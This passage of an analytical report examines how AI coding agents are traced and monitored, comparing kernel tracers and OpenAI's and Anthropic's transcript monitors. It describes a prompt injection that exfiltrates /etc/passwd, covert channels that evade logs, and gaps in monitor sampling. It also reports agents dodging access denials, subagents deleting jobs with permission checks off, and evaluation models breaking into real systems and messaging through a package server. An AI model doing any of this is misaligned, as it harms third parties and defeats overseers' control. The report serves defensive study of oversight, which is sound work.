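Zheng and colleagues, who built the tracer AgentSight, call this a semantic gap between an agent's intent and its actions. By "intent" they mean the text that passes between the agent and its model. In their example, a developer asks an agent to reorganise some code, but the agent reads a hostile web page and inserts a backdoor instead. A tool-call log would show a script that ran successfully, and a kernel log would show a shell writing to a file. Both entries would look the same if the agent had reorganised the code as asked.

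### How much each record misses

King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, measured this gap. They ran Claude Code in 4,047 sessions, some with an attack and some without, and kept the transcript, the list of available tools and a system call log for each. They gave ten automated detectors either the application record, the kernel record or both. A detector's score was the chance that it rated a randomly chosen malicious session as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5.

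In one type of attack, a credential ended up in a log file without any sign of it in the transcript. The detectors averaged 0.59 with the application record and 0.98 with the kernel record. In another, planted text in retrieved material affected only what the agent wrote, and the detectors averaged 0.91 with the application record and 0.70 with the kernel record. For attacks that manipulated the agent's preferences, they averaged only 0.69 and 0.70 with each record alone, but 0.83 with both. With both records, the average was above 0.75 for all 12 types of attack. King and colleagues also list three types that leave no trace in either record: altered tool results, signals in the timing of calls, and messages hidden in whitespace.

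King and colleagues kept the sessions apart by running each one in its own container with its own tracer. In a test of 30 sessions, run three at a time, none of the 8,240 events appeared in the wrong session's log. An organisation that starts every task in a fresh container can therefore link a kernel event to its task without guesswork. King and colleagues exclude agents that start without such a wrapper, agents already running when the tracer starts, and agents built into code editors. They also do not solve the harder problem of linking an event to one tool call within a session.

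### How AgentSight joins the two records

AgentSight works on this harder problem. It observes an agent from outside, with no changes to the agent's code.

1. The agent program encrypts its messages to the model provider. AgentSight attaches probes to the encryption and decryption functions in libraries such as OpenSSL, and copies the text just before encryption or just after decryption.
2. The provider may send a reply in fragments, which AgentSight reassembles.
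3. eBPF programs in the kernel record program starts and selected system calls, including ones that open files and network connections.
4. A filter in the kernel follows every process that the agent program starts, directly or indirectly, and discards events from all other processes.
5. An ordinary process links each model reply to the events that it appears to have triggered.
6. A second language model, with instructions to act as a security analyst, reads the joined record and returns an explanation and a confidence score.

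The fifth step relies on process lineage, timing and argument matching. For timing, AgentSight looks for events within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a reply. For argument matching, it compares file names, web addresses and commands in the reply with the arguments of later system calls.

For the test suite, all three signals could link the shell to the reply. The reply contains `npm test`, and 20 milliseconds later a child of the agent program starts with `npm test` among its arguments. The helper is harder to link because it might start four seconds into the test run, long after the window has closed, and the reply doesn't include its file or its address. Only lineage connects it to the shell, and through the shell to the reply.

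The paper says the three signals together can "definitively establish causal relationships", but its description of the implementation calls the same step "heuristic linking", which is more accurate. The paper doesn't explain how AgentSight resolves disagreements between the signals. It also doesn't say whether AgentSight looks up in the kernel which file a descriptor number refers to or keeps its own list, as Janus did, which led to false information there.

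Reading the model traffic has become more complicated since the paper. Claude Code and Node.js programs carry their own copy of the encryption library inside the program file, so a probe on the system's copy captures none of their traffic. According to the documentation for version 1.0.29, also by Zheng and colleagues, AgentSight finds the right file if it starts the agent itself. The user has to supply the file's location to attach AgentSight to a Claude process already running.

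AgentSight can't trace Cursor's editor this way. Even if it captured the traffic, it couldn't recognise the model's messages in Cursor's data format. It reads Cursor's session files instead, although according to the same documentation, logs under an agent's control can be "incomplete, disabled, or modified". When AgentSight lacks the privileges for eBPF, its live view relies on session files and snapshots of the process table, which can miss a helper process that runs for 40 milliseconds.

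By default, AgentSight also saves its recordings in the current directory, which is often the project where the agent can change and delete files.

### Overhead and a prompt-injection test

In the 2025 paper, Zheng and colleagues timed Claude Code on three tasks, running each three times with AgentSight and three times without. Bao, Liu and colleagues timed AgentSight and their own tracer on similar tasks in *AgentLoupe* (2026), with five runs each.

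| Task | AgentSight (Zheng and colleagues) | AgentSight (Bao and colleagues) | AgentLoupe (Bao and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling a project | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |

The AgentSight paper reports less than 3 percent overhead. The average was 2.9 percent, but two of the three tasks had higher overhead. The code-writing task took 23.6 seconds with tracing and 22.5 without, a difference that one slow reply from the model could produce. Bao and colleagues note that on longer tasks, network delays and the number of model turns vary by much more than the tracer's overhead. The two teams also disagree about which task AgentSight slows most. Its overhead is probably a few percent, but these tests can't establish it more precisely.

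The main test of detection was a prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in text the agent will read. The agent's task was to download and build a C project. The project's README sent it to a web page where a hidden prompt presented an extra command as a necessary build step. The agent ran the command, which read `/etc/passwd`, a file that lists a machine's user accounts, and sent its contents to an outside server.

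AgentSight captured the sequence from the page visit to the outgoing connection. It merged 521 events into 37, and the second model gave the result a high attack score because the actions didn't fit the agent's stated goal. This is good evidence that the joined record can expose an attack that neither record would explain alone. But it was one attack, and the paper doesn't report how often the second model flags harmless work. The second model also reads text that the attacker wrote, and Zheng and colleagues did not test whether that text could mislead it too.

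Two other cases involved faults without an attacker. In one, an agent kept calling a search tool with the same wrong arguments, and the second model identified the loop. In the other, six agents worked on one repository and produced 3,153 events after merging. The record showed that some agents were waiting for files that others had locked. A developer could use either result without being certain of every link.

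### The claim that nothing goes unobserved

According to the paper, kernel monitoring ensures that "no system action from process creation to file I/O goes unobserved". But the paper names a much narrower set of events, namely program starts and "relevant" system calls such as `openat2`, `connect` and `execve`. The list of calls is not exhaustive, but it includes none that read, write, rename or delete a file.

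The filter narrows the record further by removing everything outside the agent's process tree. This makes the log manageable, and Zheng and colleagues say it prevents data loss, but they report no count of lost events, even for the parallel compilation. Tracee and Tetragon, which also use eBPF, lost a significant share of events when Sekar's team compiled the Linux kernel.

Measuring a miss rate requires an independent list of what happened, like the one Wong and Chen used to test their poller. The AgentSight paper has no comparable test, so AgentSight's miss rate is unknown. The claim is plausible about what passes through the kernel, but that doesn't mean AgentSight records all of it.

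### When lineage and timing mislead

AgentSight could link an event to the wrong decision even if it missed nothing. Wong and Chen warn that matching the two records by time is unsafe when several activities overlap, and that blaming agent A for agent B's action can be worse than leaving the cause unknown.

Parallel agents are the simplest case. Suppose one agent program runs two subagents, and each receives a reply telling it to run `npm test`. The replies arrive 200 milliseconds apart, and a shell starts 100 milliseconds after the second. The shell is within 500 milliseconds of both replies, and its command matches both. Lineage may not help, because a subagent can share a process with its parent. Wong and Chen's tool, ExecWeave, makes no link when several processes fit one command. When they forced it to choose the nearest process instead, it produced false links.

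Services that were already running cause a different error. If the test suite changes a record through a database server, a filter based on process lineage keeps the connection to the server but discards the server's own events. A long-running process may also serve several requests without starting a new process, so a tool that matches commands to process starts will find no match.

Linking events to an agent by process lineage or by timing fails for delayed jobs. Bao and colleagues describe an agent that writes a malicious script and adds it to cron, the system's job scheduler. An hour later, cron starts a shell that runs the script and connects to the attacker. The shell descends from cron, and the hour's delay far exceeds a 500-millisecond window. Bao and colleagues conclude from AgentSight's design that it would not connect the shell to the agent. They did not run AgentSight on this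 attack, and they list such comparisons as future work.

### Labels that travel with processes and files

Three systems from 2026 handle some of these cases by labelling the agent's activity inside the kernel. When a labelled process writes a file, the label passes to the file, and it can pass to a process that later uses the file. CamFlow can follow data from a marked credentials file in a similar way. The newer systems differ in what the label represents.

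| System | What a label represents | Reads model traffic | Where labels can travel | Reported overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActPlane (June) | A source named in a rule, such as an agent program or a secret file | No | Processes, files and network endpoints | 1.9–8.4% |
| Agent-Warden (September) | A link to a monitored agent | No | Processes and regular files | 0.2–3.5% |
| AgentLoupe (October) | A particular exchange with the model | Yes | Processes, files and network sockets | 4.5–8.0% |

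*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses labels to enforce rules such as "run tests before committing" or "data read from this file must not reach the network". A process that reads a secret file takes on that file's label, and a later attempt to connect to the network can trigger the rule. The label links the two events, so the link doesn't have to be inferred from timing. Each rule applies to a process and its descendants, so agents running in separate process trees can have different rules. But a label that identifies a process as Claude Code doesn't show which of the model's replies led to an action.

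The team tested ActPlane on 114 recorded sequences in which an agent broke a rule. It detected 77 percent of them, compared with 34 to 40 percent for three methods that checked tool calls. Those methods missed almost every case in which the forbidden action was hidden inside another program, as the helper's connection is hidden inside the test command. Most of ActPlane's misses came from rules that were too narrow. After the rules were revised once, it handled 26 of the 28 failed cases correctly.

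A second test used 361 workplace tasks that tempt an agent into unsafe behaviour. Without ActPlane, the agent behaved unsafely in 106 of them. ActPlane stopped the unsafe action in 78 of these, or 74 percent. It also intervened in 16 percent of the tasks that had been safe without it.

The 28 failures included harmful chat messages and harmful file contents, which ActPlane isn't designed to detect. In others, the effect took place inside a service, such as a file upload or a database change. Zheng and colleagues say that a suitable rule existed in these cases, but that the agent reached the same result by a route their hooks didn't cover. They claim only that ActPlane checks every event "delivered to a configured hook", a more careful claim than AgentSight's.

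The overheads in the table vary with the workload and the number of rules. With 32 rules, replaying an agent's tool calls took 1.9 percent longer and compiling the Linux kernel took 6.5 percent longer. The highest overhead, 8.4 percent, was with 100 rules. None of these runs triggered a rule.

Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, concentrate on the step from one process to another through a file. Agent-Warden has four rules:

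- A new process inherits its parent's mark.
- A marked process that writes to a file marks the file.
- A process that reads a marked file becomes marked.
- When a marked process exits, its parent becomes marked.

In Agent-Warden's test, an agent's script wrote a file and another process renamed it. A monitoring script unconnected to the agent then started a program that read the file. The agent's application-level trace ended before the program read the file, but Agent-Warden followed the mark to that program. It reconstructed the expected chain in all 120 runs, 30 for each combination of two processor types and two methods of storing the marks. Every run used the same prepared sequence, so the result shows that the four rules work reliably but gives little information about how often they miss or wrongly mark other activity.

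The fourth rule keeps short-lived processes connected to their parents, but it marks the parent even if the parent never used the child's output. Cui and colleagues accept these false links in order to miss fewer real ones. Marks can then spread widely. If a backup program reads one marked file, every regular file it writes afterwards becomes marked. If a process's original parent has already exited, the mark may go to a system process such as systemd, whose later children would inherit it.

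Agent-Warden doesn't record prompts, operations through io_uring, or reads and writes through mapped memory. It doesn't record network connections yet either, though its designers plan to add them, so it would follow the helper to `config.json` but have no entry for the connection. Its marks on files exist only in the kernel's memory, so they disappear when the machine restarts, or earlier if the kernel runs short of memory and discards its information about the file. A job that runs an hour later may still be linked to the agent, but not if the machine has restarted in between.

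Of the three, only AgentLoupe labels individual exchanges with the model. It reads the traffic with the same kind of probe as AgentSight, recognises a new prompt by keywords near the start of the message, and gives it a number. The thread that sent the prompt carries this number and passes it to the processes it starts, which pass it to the files they write and the network sockets they use. Every event in the log then has a number, so events do not need to be matched to replies afterwards.

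Bao and colleagues tested this on the cron attack. The script kept the number of the exchange that created it. When the scheduler opened and ran the script an hour later, AgentLoupe recovered the number and linked the outgoing connection to the original request. In a second test, one session planted a command in `AGENTS.md`, a file of instructions for agents, and a later session carried it out. The log linked the two sessions through the file.

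They describe these links as "definitive", but a label can spread to activity unrelated to the agent. AgentLoupe passes on a file's label when a process opens the file, whereas Agent-Warden waits until the process has read something. To limit the spread, AgentLoupe gives each independent prompt a new number and blocks labels from another session or older than the current one, though it still logs the blocked transfers as possible connections. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that labels may still spread too far, and that they have not measured how often AgentLoupe makes false links or misses real ones.

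### Observed and inferred links for the helper

ExecWeave offers a useful way to present such a record. It marks each link between a tool call and a process as inferred and non-causal, and keeps the events that support the link. The table separates inferred links from supporting events in the same way for the test suite, using the kind of record AgentSight produces.

| Link | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
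| Developer's request to model's reply | Both appear in the decrypted traffic | Observed |
| Model's reply to shell | Matching command, start within 500 milliseconds, and descent from the agent program | Inferred |
| Shell to test runner to helper | The kernel's record of each new process | Observed |
| Helper to `config.json` | The system call that opened the file | Opening observed, reading inferred |
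| Helper to remote address | The system call that requested the connection | Observed |
| File's contents to remote address | One process opened the file and then connected | Inferred |
| Connection to the purpose of the task | The second model's judgement | Inferred |

AgentLoupe would strengthen the second link, because the shell would carry the exchange's number, but that number would not prove that the reply caused the shell to start. Wong and Chen note more generally that a shared identifier can establish that two records belong together without establishing that one event caused the other.

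The reply that led to the test run may also be the wrong one to investigate. Suppose that an hour earlier, planted text had led the agent to install a stranger's package, and the helper came from that package. AgentSight's signals would link the helper to the harmless reply containing `npm test`. With AgentLoupe, the package's files would carry the number of the exchange that installed them. The helper would probably keep the newer number from the test run, but the log would include the blocked transfer of the older number, which an investigator could trace to the installation.

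ExecWeave also grades each finding by its weakest link. Direct evidence from system calls can receive an A, and an inferred link receives a D. The finding that the developer's request led to the helper's connection would therefore get a D, even though the kernel recorded most of the steps. If the agent had run only this task in its own container, as in the sessions King's team recorded, an investigator could link the connection to the task without the inferred step.

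## Full records and sampled review at OpenAI and Anthropic

King's team recorded about 4,000 agent sessions for its study. OpenAI and Anthropic have to monitor millions, many of them from agents working on the companies' own code and computing clusters. Both rely heavily on language models that read transcripts afterwards and pass worrying ones to human reviewers. In 2026 both companies published figures on how much those models read.

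### OpenAI's 99.9 percent

OpenAI described its system in March 2026. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the monitor is GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of OpenAI's own models. After a session ends, the monitor receives the whole conversation, including the user's messages, the agent's reasoning, and the tool calls and their outputs. It looks for behaviour that conflicts with the user's intent or with company rules, and assigns a category and a severity within 30 minutes.

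In five months, the system reviewed tens of millions of sessions, covering more than 99.9 percent of traffic. It gave no real session the highest severity rating, which OpenAI reserves for behavior such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 sessions received a moderate rating, many of them from staff deliberately testing the system.

One case shows the advantage of reading whole sessions. An agent got the error "Access is denied" and tried several ways around it. It disguised suspicious content and split the work into small steps, none of which looked obviously wrong, before it settled on an approach that respected the restriction. A reviewer who sampled single tool calls could have approved each one. OpenAI found that its own instructions to the agent had encouraged this behavior, and rewriting them made such incidents rarer but didn't end them.

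OpenAI acknowledges it can't yet measure with confidence how much the monitor misses in real traffic. The monitor did flag every session that employees had reported separately, which is a useful check, but its strength depends on the number of reports. If employees had reported 20 sessions, a monitor that misses one bad session in ten would still have caught all 20 about 12 percent of the time. Employees also tend to notice conspicuous faults, which are probably the easiest for a monitor to catch too. The latest version of the monitor got a perfect score on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code changes, but OpenAI said the test was easier than real use in several respects.

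The 99.9 percent figure is a share of traffic, not of actions. A monitor that read the whole transcript of the test run would still miss the helper's connection, because the transcript doesn't record it.

### The sessions outside the monitor

The uncovered traffic came mainly from custom or local setups. Suppose OpenAI ran 20 million sessions and the monitor missed 0.1 percent of them, or 20,000. The monitor raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, which would be about one per 20,000 sessions. If the uncovered sessions were like the rest, monitoring them would have raised about one more moderate alert.

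There is little reason to expect the unmonitored sessions to be like the rest. People usually build their own setup because the standard one doesn't do what they need. A custom setup may have broader permissions, older instructions or access to unusual machines, and it may lack the standard safeguards for the same reason it lacks the monitor. If these sessions went wrong 100 times as often as the others, the missing 0.1 percent would contain 100 cases, a tenth as many as the monitor found in all the others.

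A random sample doesn't have this problem, because chance alone decides which sessions go unread. Reviewers who read a random 10 percent of sessions can learn a good deal about how often things go wrong in the rest. Even if they read 99.9 percent, they can learn almost nothing about the remaining sessions if those are missing because of how someone set them up. An adversarial agent that knew about the gap could also try to move its work there.

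### Anthropic's sampling rates

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has an appendix on monitoring internal use of its models. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the rates at which two monitors, both Claude models, read this traffic. A completion is a single reply from the model, and the prompt is everything the model received before that reply.

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share read |
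|---|---|---|
| Completions with extended reasoning from the most common agent programs | Completion only | All |
| Other completions with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Completion only | 5% |
| Tool calls that might have a serious effect, from the most common coding agents | Prompt and completion | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and completion | 0.2% |
| All traffic | Prompt and completion | 0.02%, but not consistently |

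The second monitor also reads anything that the first one flags.

These percentages are harder to interpret than OpenAI's because they apply to individual requests, and one session can involve hundreds. If Anthropic samples each request independently, the chance that the 25 percent sample includes at least one request from a session with ten serious tool calls is 94 percent. For a session with 100 requests in the 0.2 percent category, the chance that at least one is sampled is 18 percent.

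A single request sampled late in a session may also reveal hours of earlier work, because agent programs typically send the conversation so far with every request, as Codex does. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), about half of the text from agent programs reaches the second monitor at some point. This repetition may be why that share is larger than the 25 percent sample.

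After both monitors, another stage removes common false alarms and summarises what is left. Researchers then read about 50 sessions a week. thezvi notes that in Anthropic's tests the filtering stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the real problems.

Anthropic admits that a model with a good understanding of its situation could in principle predict some of the gaps in the monitoring, and that there are simple ways to turn the monitoring off. It left the details out of the public version. ai.rud.is reports that a staff member of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the system and found several more weaknesses, only some of which Anthropic has fixed. thezvi objects to exempting any type of traffic from monitoring, and suggests that every output should have a small random chance of review,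 however harmless it seems.

This objection matters because Anthropic's case for low risk depends partly on monitors having many chances to catch a model. In thezvi's paraphrase, one of its arguments is that a model would have to think about causing serious harm so often that the monitors would catch it at least once. The sampling formula is based on the same reasoning, which fails if there are only a few attempts or if all of them are unmonitored.

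### The jobs that an unlogged agent deleted

Section 5.2.5 of the Risk Report describes agents that the monitors didn't cover at all. As ai.rud.is recounts it, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster (a large group of connected computers) that held very sensitive resources. Anthropic was not logging this employee's AI use, and its offline monitors didn't cover that use. Because of old instructions that nobody had revisited, the agent started subagents with their permission checks turned off, and the monitors didn't cover the subagents either.

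Anthropic discovered the agents because one subagent deleted a large number of computing jobs that people had submitted to the cluster. The monitors had nothing to read, so none had raised an alert.

An action's effects reveal it only if someone notices them. People look for their jobs when they disappear. If the subagent had instead copied some of the sensitive resources elsewhere, every job would have kept running, and there might have been no reason to investigate. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often unlogged agents do something wrong.

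Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but says it can't confirm this because it has no monitoring record. A transcript would have contained the subagent's command, any list of jobs it had read beforehand, and its reasoning at the time. If the subagent had tried to select its own jobs and failed, the command would probably have shown it. The cluster may have kept its own record of which account deleted which jobs, but that record would look the same whether the deletion was deliberate or a mistake.

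The incident also shows how several gaps can occur together. The employee was exempt from logging, the task was open-ended, the instructions were out of date, the permission checks were off, and the cluster was one of the most sensitive. This combination would be very rare if the conditions were independent, but one unlogged session passed most of them on to every subagent it started. A risk estimate based on the logged sessions would not have included anything like this incident.

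Anthropic now has controls that it says would very likely have stopped the subagents from skipping their permission checks. When the report came out, Anthropic had only partly closed the monitoring gap. In a passage that thezvi quotes, it says offline monitoring "still doesn't cover all employees" or all use of the most sensitive clusters.

### Three searches of the evaluation transcripts

Anthropic took months to discover another set of incidents, although it had far better records of them. Its cybersecurity evaluations give a model a fictional scenario, a target machine and a secret to retrieve from that machine. In some evaluations built by an outside partner, the instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake left it connected. In a few runs, the model broke into real organisations' systems.

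At the time, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations, including in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic learned of the break-ins only after 21 July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* explains that this disclosure prompted a large review of old transcripts.

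The first search covered 141,006 runs and found three incidents across six runs, four of which affected the same organisation (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic published the result on 30 July. CyberScoop reports that two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusions until Anthropic contacted them. For those two, the transcripts may have been the only evidence anyone would have read.

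Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company relied on an agentic search, in which an AI agent decides where and how to look, because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found this set in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, and the set contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched much more widely.

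| Search | Transcripts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July | About 141,000 in which Anthropic believed that Claude could have reached the internet during a cybersecurity evaluation | Three incidents in six runs |
| August | A set that the July search had missed | A fourth incident, in one run |
| After the fourth incident | About 481 million from many kinds of evaluation, training and subagent logs | The same four incidents, and no others as severe |

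The July search missed a set of runs because they were not on the list to examine, so the reader never judged their transcripts. The early test of *Governed MCP* had similarly left out real paths to the system. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, had pointed to the same weakness by asking which periods, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered, and whether Anthropic could affirm that the three incidents were the only ones.

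The largest search first scanned all 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts (1.9 percent) that the scan flagged.

Finding the four known incidents again was a fairly weak test of this method. A search that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6 percent of the time. Anthropic also knew what those incidents looked like when it began the search. The first stage could detect only what the transcripts contained. In the known incidents, the model worked openly for 10 to 34 hours, which left many addresses in the text. If a helper process had made a single connection without printing anything, the session's transcript would probably have been among the 98 percent that Claude never read.

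The result also covers only cases of similar or worse severity. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious cases. In some, Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and in others it submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic says the cases identified so far had minimal real-world impact.

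### Seven runs in a 10 percent sample

The four incidents took place in seven runs. Suppose that Anthropic had reviewed a random 10 percent of its evaluation transcripts and that the reviewer recognised every break-in it read. By the sampling formula, the chance of missing all seven runs is

(1 − 0.1)⁷ ≈ 0.48.

A 10 percent sample would have had about a 48 percent chance of missing every break-in. To reduce that chance to 5 percent, Anthropic would have had to review about 35 percent of its transcripts. If the reviewer recognised only four break-ins in five, the chance of missing them all in the 10 percent sample would rise to 56 percent.

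The 52 percent chance of finding something is also less reassuring than it looks, because four of the seven runs belonged to one incident. The sample had a 34 percent chance of including at least one of those four, but only a 10 percent chance of including each of the other three, which were separate incidents. In one of those three, the incident that concerned Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 systems installed it. On average, the sample would have found 0.64 incidents out of four.

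Finding one incident could still have been enough if it had led to a full search. All four came from the same partner's evaluations and involved the same kind of configuration mistake, so an investigator who found one would have had a good idea of where to look for the others. OpenAI's disclosure eventually served the same purpose. A single sampled incident can expose a shared cause and lead to the other incidents, provided that the company has kept the transcripts it didn't read.

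### Unread records and missing records

For months, nobody at Anthropic knew about the evaluation break-ins or, presumably, whatever else unlogged agents had done on its clusters. The company could still investigate the evaluations because it had transcripts of them. In August it read transcripts from January, and when its first search proved incomplete, it ran another. It cannot do the same for the session in which the subagent deleted the jobs, because that session was not logged.

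The transcripts also allowed Anthropic to correct its account of what the models had intended. In July it said that Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. By September, its researchers had read the reasoning more closely and examined the models' internal activity. They had also restarted the models from chosen points in the transcripts, changing the evidence they saw, to test whether they would act differently. Anthropic concluded that it should not have made such strong claims based solely on what Claude said it believed.

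In these experiments, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead with an attack much less often when the researchers added clues that it was unauthorised. Claude Mythos 5 mostly carried on when they made it clearer that the environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic may well be right that the subagent on the cluster made an honest mistake, but the company can't test that belief in any of these ways.

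A complete transcript can still mislead its reader. When Anthropic tested a new offline monitor on the Mythos 5 incident, the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated.

The Risk Report describes another failure, in which Anthropic had no alerts but still had transcripts to check. From May 2025 to April 2026, people at outside firms who gave feedback on Claude used it without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. ai.rud.is reports that this affected roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the log of what they would have flagged, so no warnings reached a reviewer for eleven months. Anthropic later ran a new classifier over the transcripts it had retained and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

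### The alerts before the Hugging Face intrusion

In August 2026, OpenAI published a technical report on how its agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face. The incident shows that capturing and reading a warning may not be enough. The table shows when OpenAI received information about the agents' behaviour and how it responded.

| Date | What OpenAI learned | Response |
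|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a package server as a message board, and saw forbidden internet access | No company-wide response by the July outage |
| 27 June | A security tool detected a scan of the internal network, and responders traced it to an evaluation | On-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed the package server's failure, and responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it | OpenAI took the server offline, kept its storage and revoked the agents' credentials |
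| 19 July | OpenAI detected suspicious internal activity | It informed Hugging Face the next day and began containment |

Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents found another way out the next day. They compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Three days later, OpenAI detected the activity that led it to the cause.

The tool's alert of 27 June recorded the scan accurately. Responders read it the same day, identified the evaluation behind it, and noticed the message board. But OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were unaware of the board and of the significance of the agents' communication. It concedes that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. Reading more transcripts would not by itself have fixed this, because the people who had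 the information didn't pass on what it meant.

Enough records survived for a detailed reconstruction. The technical report follows individual agents back to 8 May and describes what some of them reasoned at the time, so OpenAI must have kept at least some transcripts from runs that had seemed unremarkable. OpenAI also sensibly preserved the package server's storage, but agents had administrator access to that server from 26 June to 4 July and could have altered its contents. Records stored elsewhere are better evidence for that period.

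Many of the workloads also used the same credential for the package server, so a log entry there that named only the account would not have identified the agent. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new research workloads on 5 and 6 July.

The 99.9 percent figure from March is consistent with all of this because it covered coding agents in standard internal deployments. The July incident began in a research environment for evaluations, where the models ran without OpenAI's usual safeguards. Anthropic had a similar gap, writing that its work on monitoring internal agents had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all." Both companies had published or were preparing careful figures about their staff's coding agents, but the worst incidents happened in tests of what the models could do.

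### The case for reading only some transcripts

The most obvious obstacle to reviewing everything is reviewers' time. If people spent one minute on each of Anthropic's 481 million transcripts, the work would take about eight million hours, or a year's work for some 4,000 people. In practice, Anthropic's researchers read about 50 sessions a week. OpenAI's 1,000 moderate alerts over five months come to about 46 a week.

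A model can read far more, but people still have to spend time on its false alarms. Suppose a company has ten million sessions, 100 of them bad, and its monitor catches all 100 but wrongly flags one good session in 1,000. Reviewers would receive 10,100 sessions, only 1 percent of them bad. At 50 a week, reading them all would take almost four years. A filter like Anthropic's, which cuts false alarms by a factor of 185, would leave about 54 false alarms. If it also discarded half of the bad sessions, reviewers would have 104 sessions to read, about half of them bad, and could finish in about two weeks. They would never see the 50 discarded bad sessions, but without the filter they probably would not have reached most of those either.

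The monitors also cost money to run, because they are large language models that read long transcripts. Without Anthropic's simple first-stage scan, Claude would have read about 52 times as many transcripts. For routine traffic with little potential for harm, the cost may justify reviewing only a small random sample, which is enough to measure how common a problem is.

Privacy is another reason for restraint, because transcripts can contain personal messages, passwords and unpublished work. In OpenAI's system, as Tarre describes it, people see only the sessions that the monitor flags as problematic. Anthropic excludes some non-coding use from offline monitoring, though it logs most of that traffic. Both arrangements limit who reads the transcripts, but the companies still have to store them, and anyone who breaks into the store can read everything in it.

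Storage is more contentious when the data belongs to customers. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic wants to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days, including data from customers whose current terms allow no retention. Anthropic says that some attacks can be seen only across many requests, because each request looks harmless alone, and that it has caught several this way. Keeping data for 30 days would help with a campaign that lasts a week or two, but it would not have preserved a January transcript until August, when Anthropic found its fourth incident.

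It is therefore easier to defend reviewing only a sample of the records than recording only a sample of what agents do, because a developer may learn only later what to look for. In January, for example, Anthropic did not know that it should check its evaluations for open internet connections.

### Changes since the incidents

Both companies have since extended their monitoring to evaluations and research, and are trying to stop some actions before they happen. The plan in OpenAI's technical report includes better alerts, more monitoring of models' reasoning, and a central process for responding to incidents. The central process most directly addresses the failure of 27 June. OpenAI also says that safeguards it already used in its products would have recognised the agents' behaviour as unsafe, so part of the remedy is to use existing tools in more places.

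Anthropic paused its cybersecurity evaluations and built a classifier that checks tool calls as they happen. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the call, ends the task and alerts a person if a model tries to escape from its test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. A version for training environments is modified to try to avoid rewarding models for evading it. In later tests, live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents.

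The company also expanded offline monitoring to cover most other internal use of its most advanced agents. Some sessions are still not covered, and as with OpenAI's 0.1 percent, it matters which ones. The company is also building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections, which would address the conditions behind the deleted jobs. Outside partners that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now commit to practices that include continuous monitoring of the model's reasoning, actions and network activity. Network monitoring could reveal a connection that never appears in a transcript.

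Outsiders have had few ways to check the coverage figures. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses the part of the report that includes the monitoring appendix. The reviewers describe it as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal version of the report, so they could examine Anthropic's reasoning but not count its logs. METR has much wider access for its separate investigation of the four evaluation incidents. Its agreement with Anthropic lets it read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and question employees, who are allowed to share confidential information.
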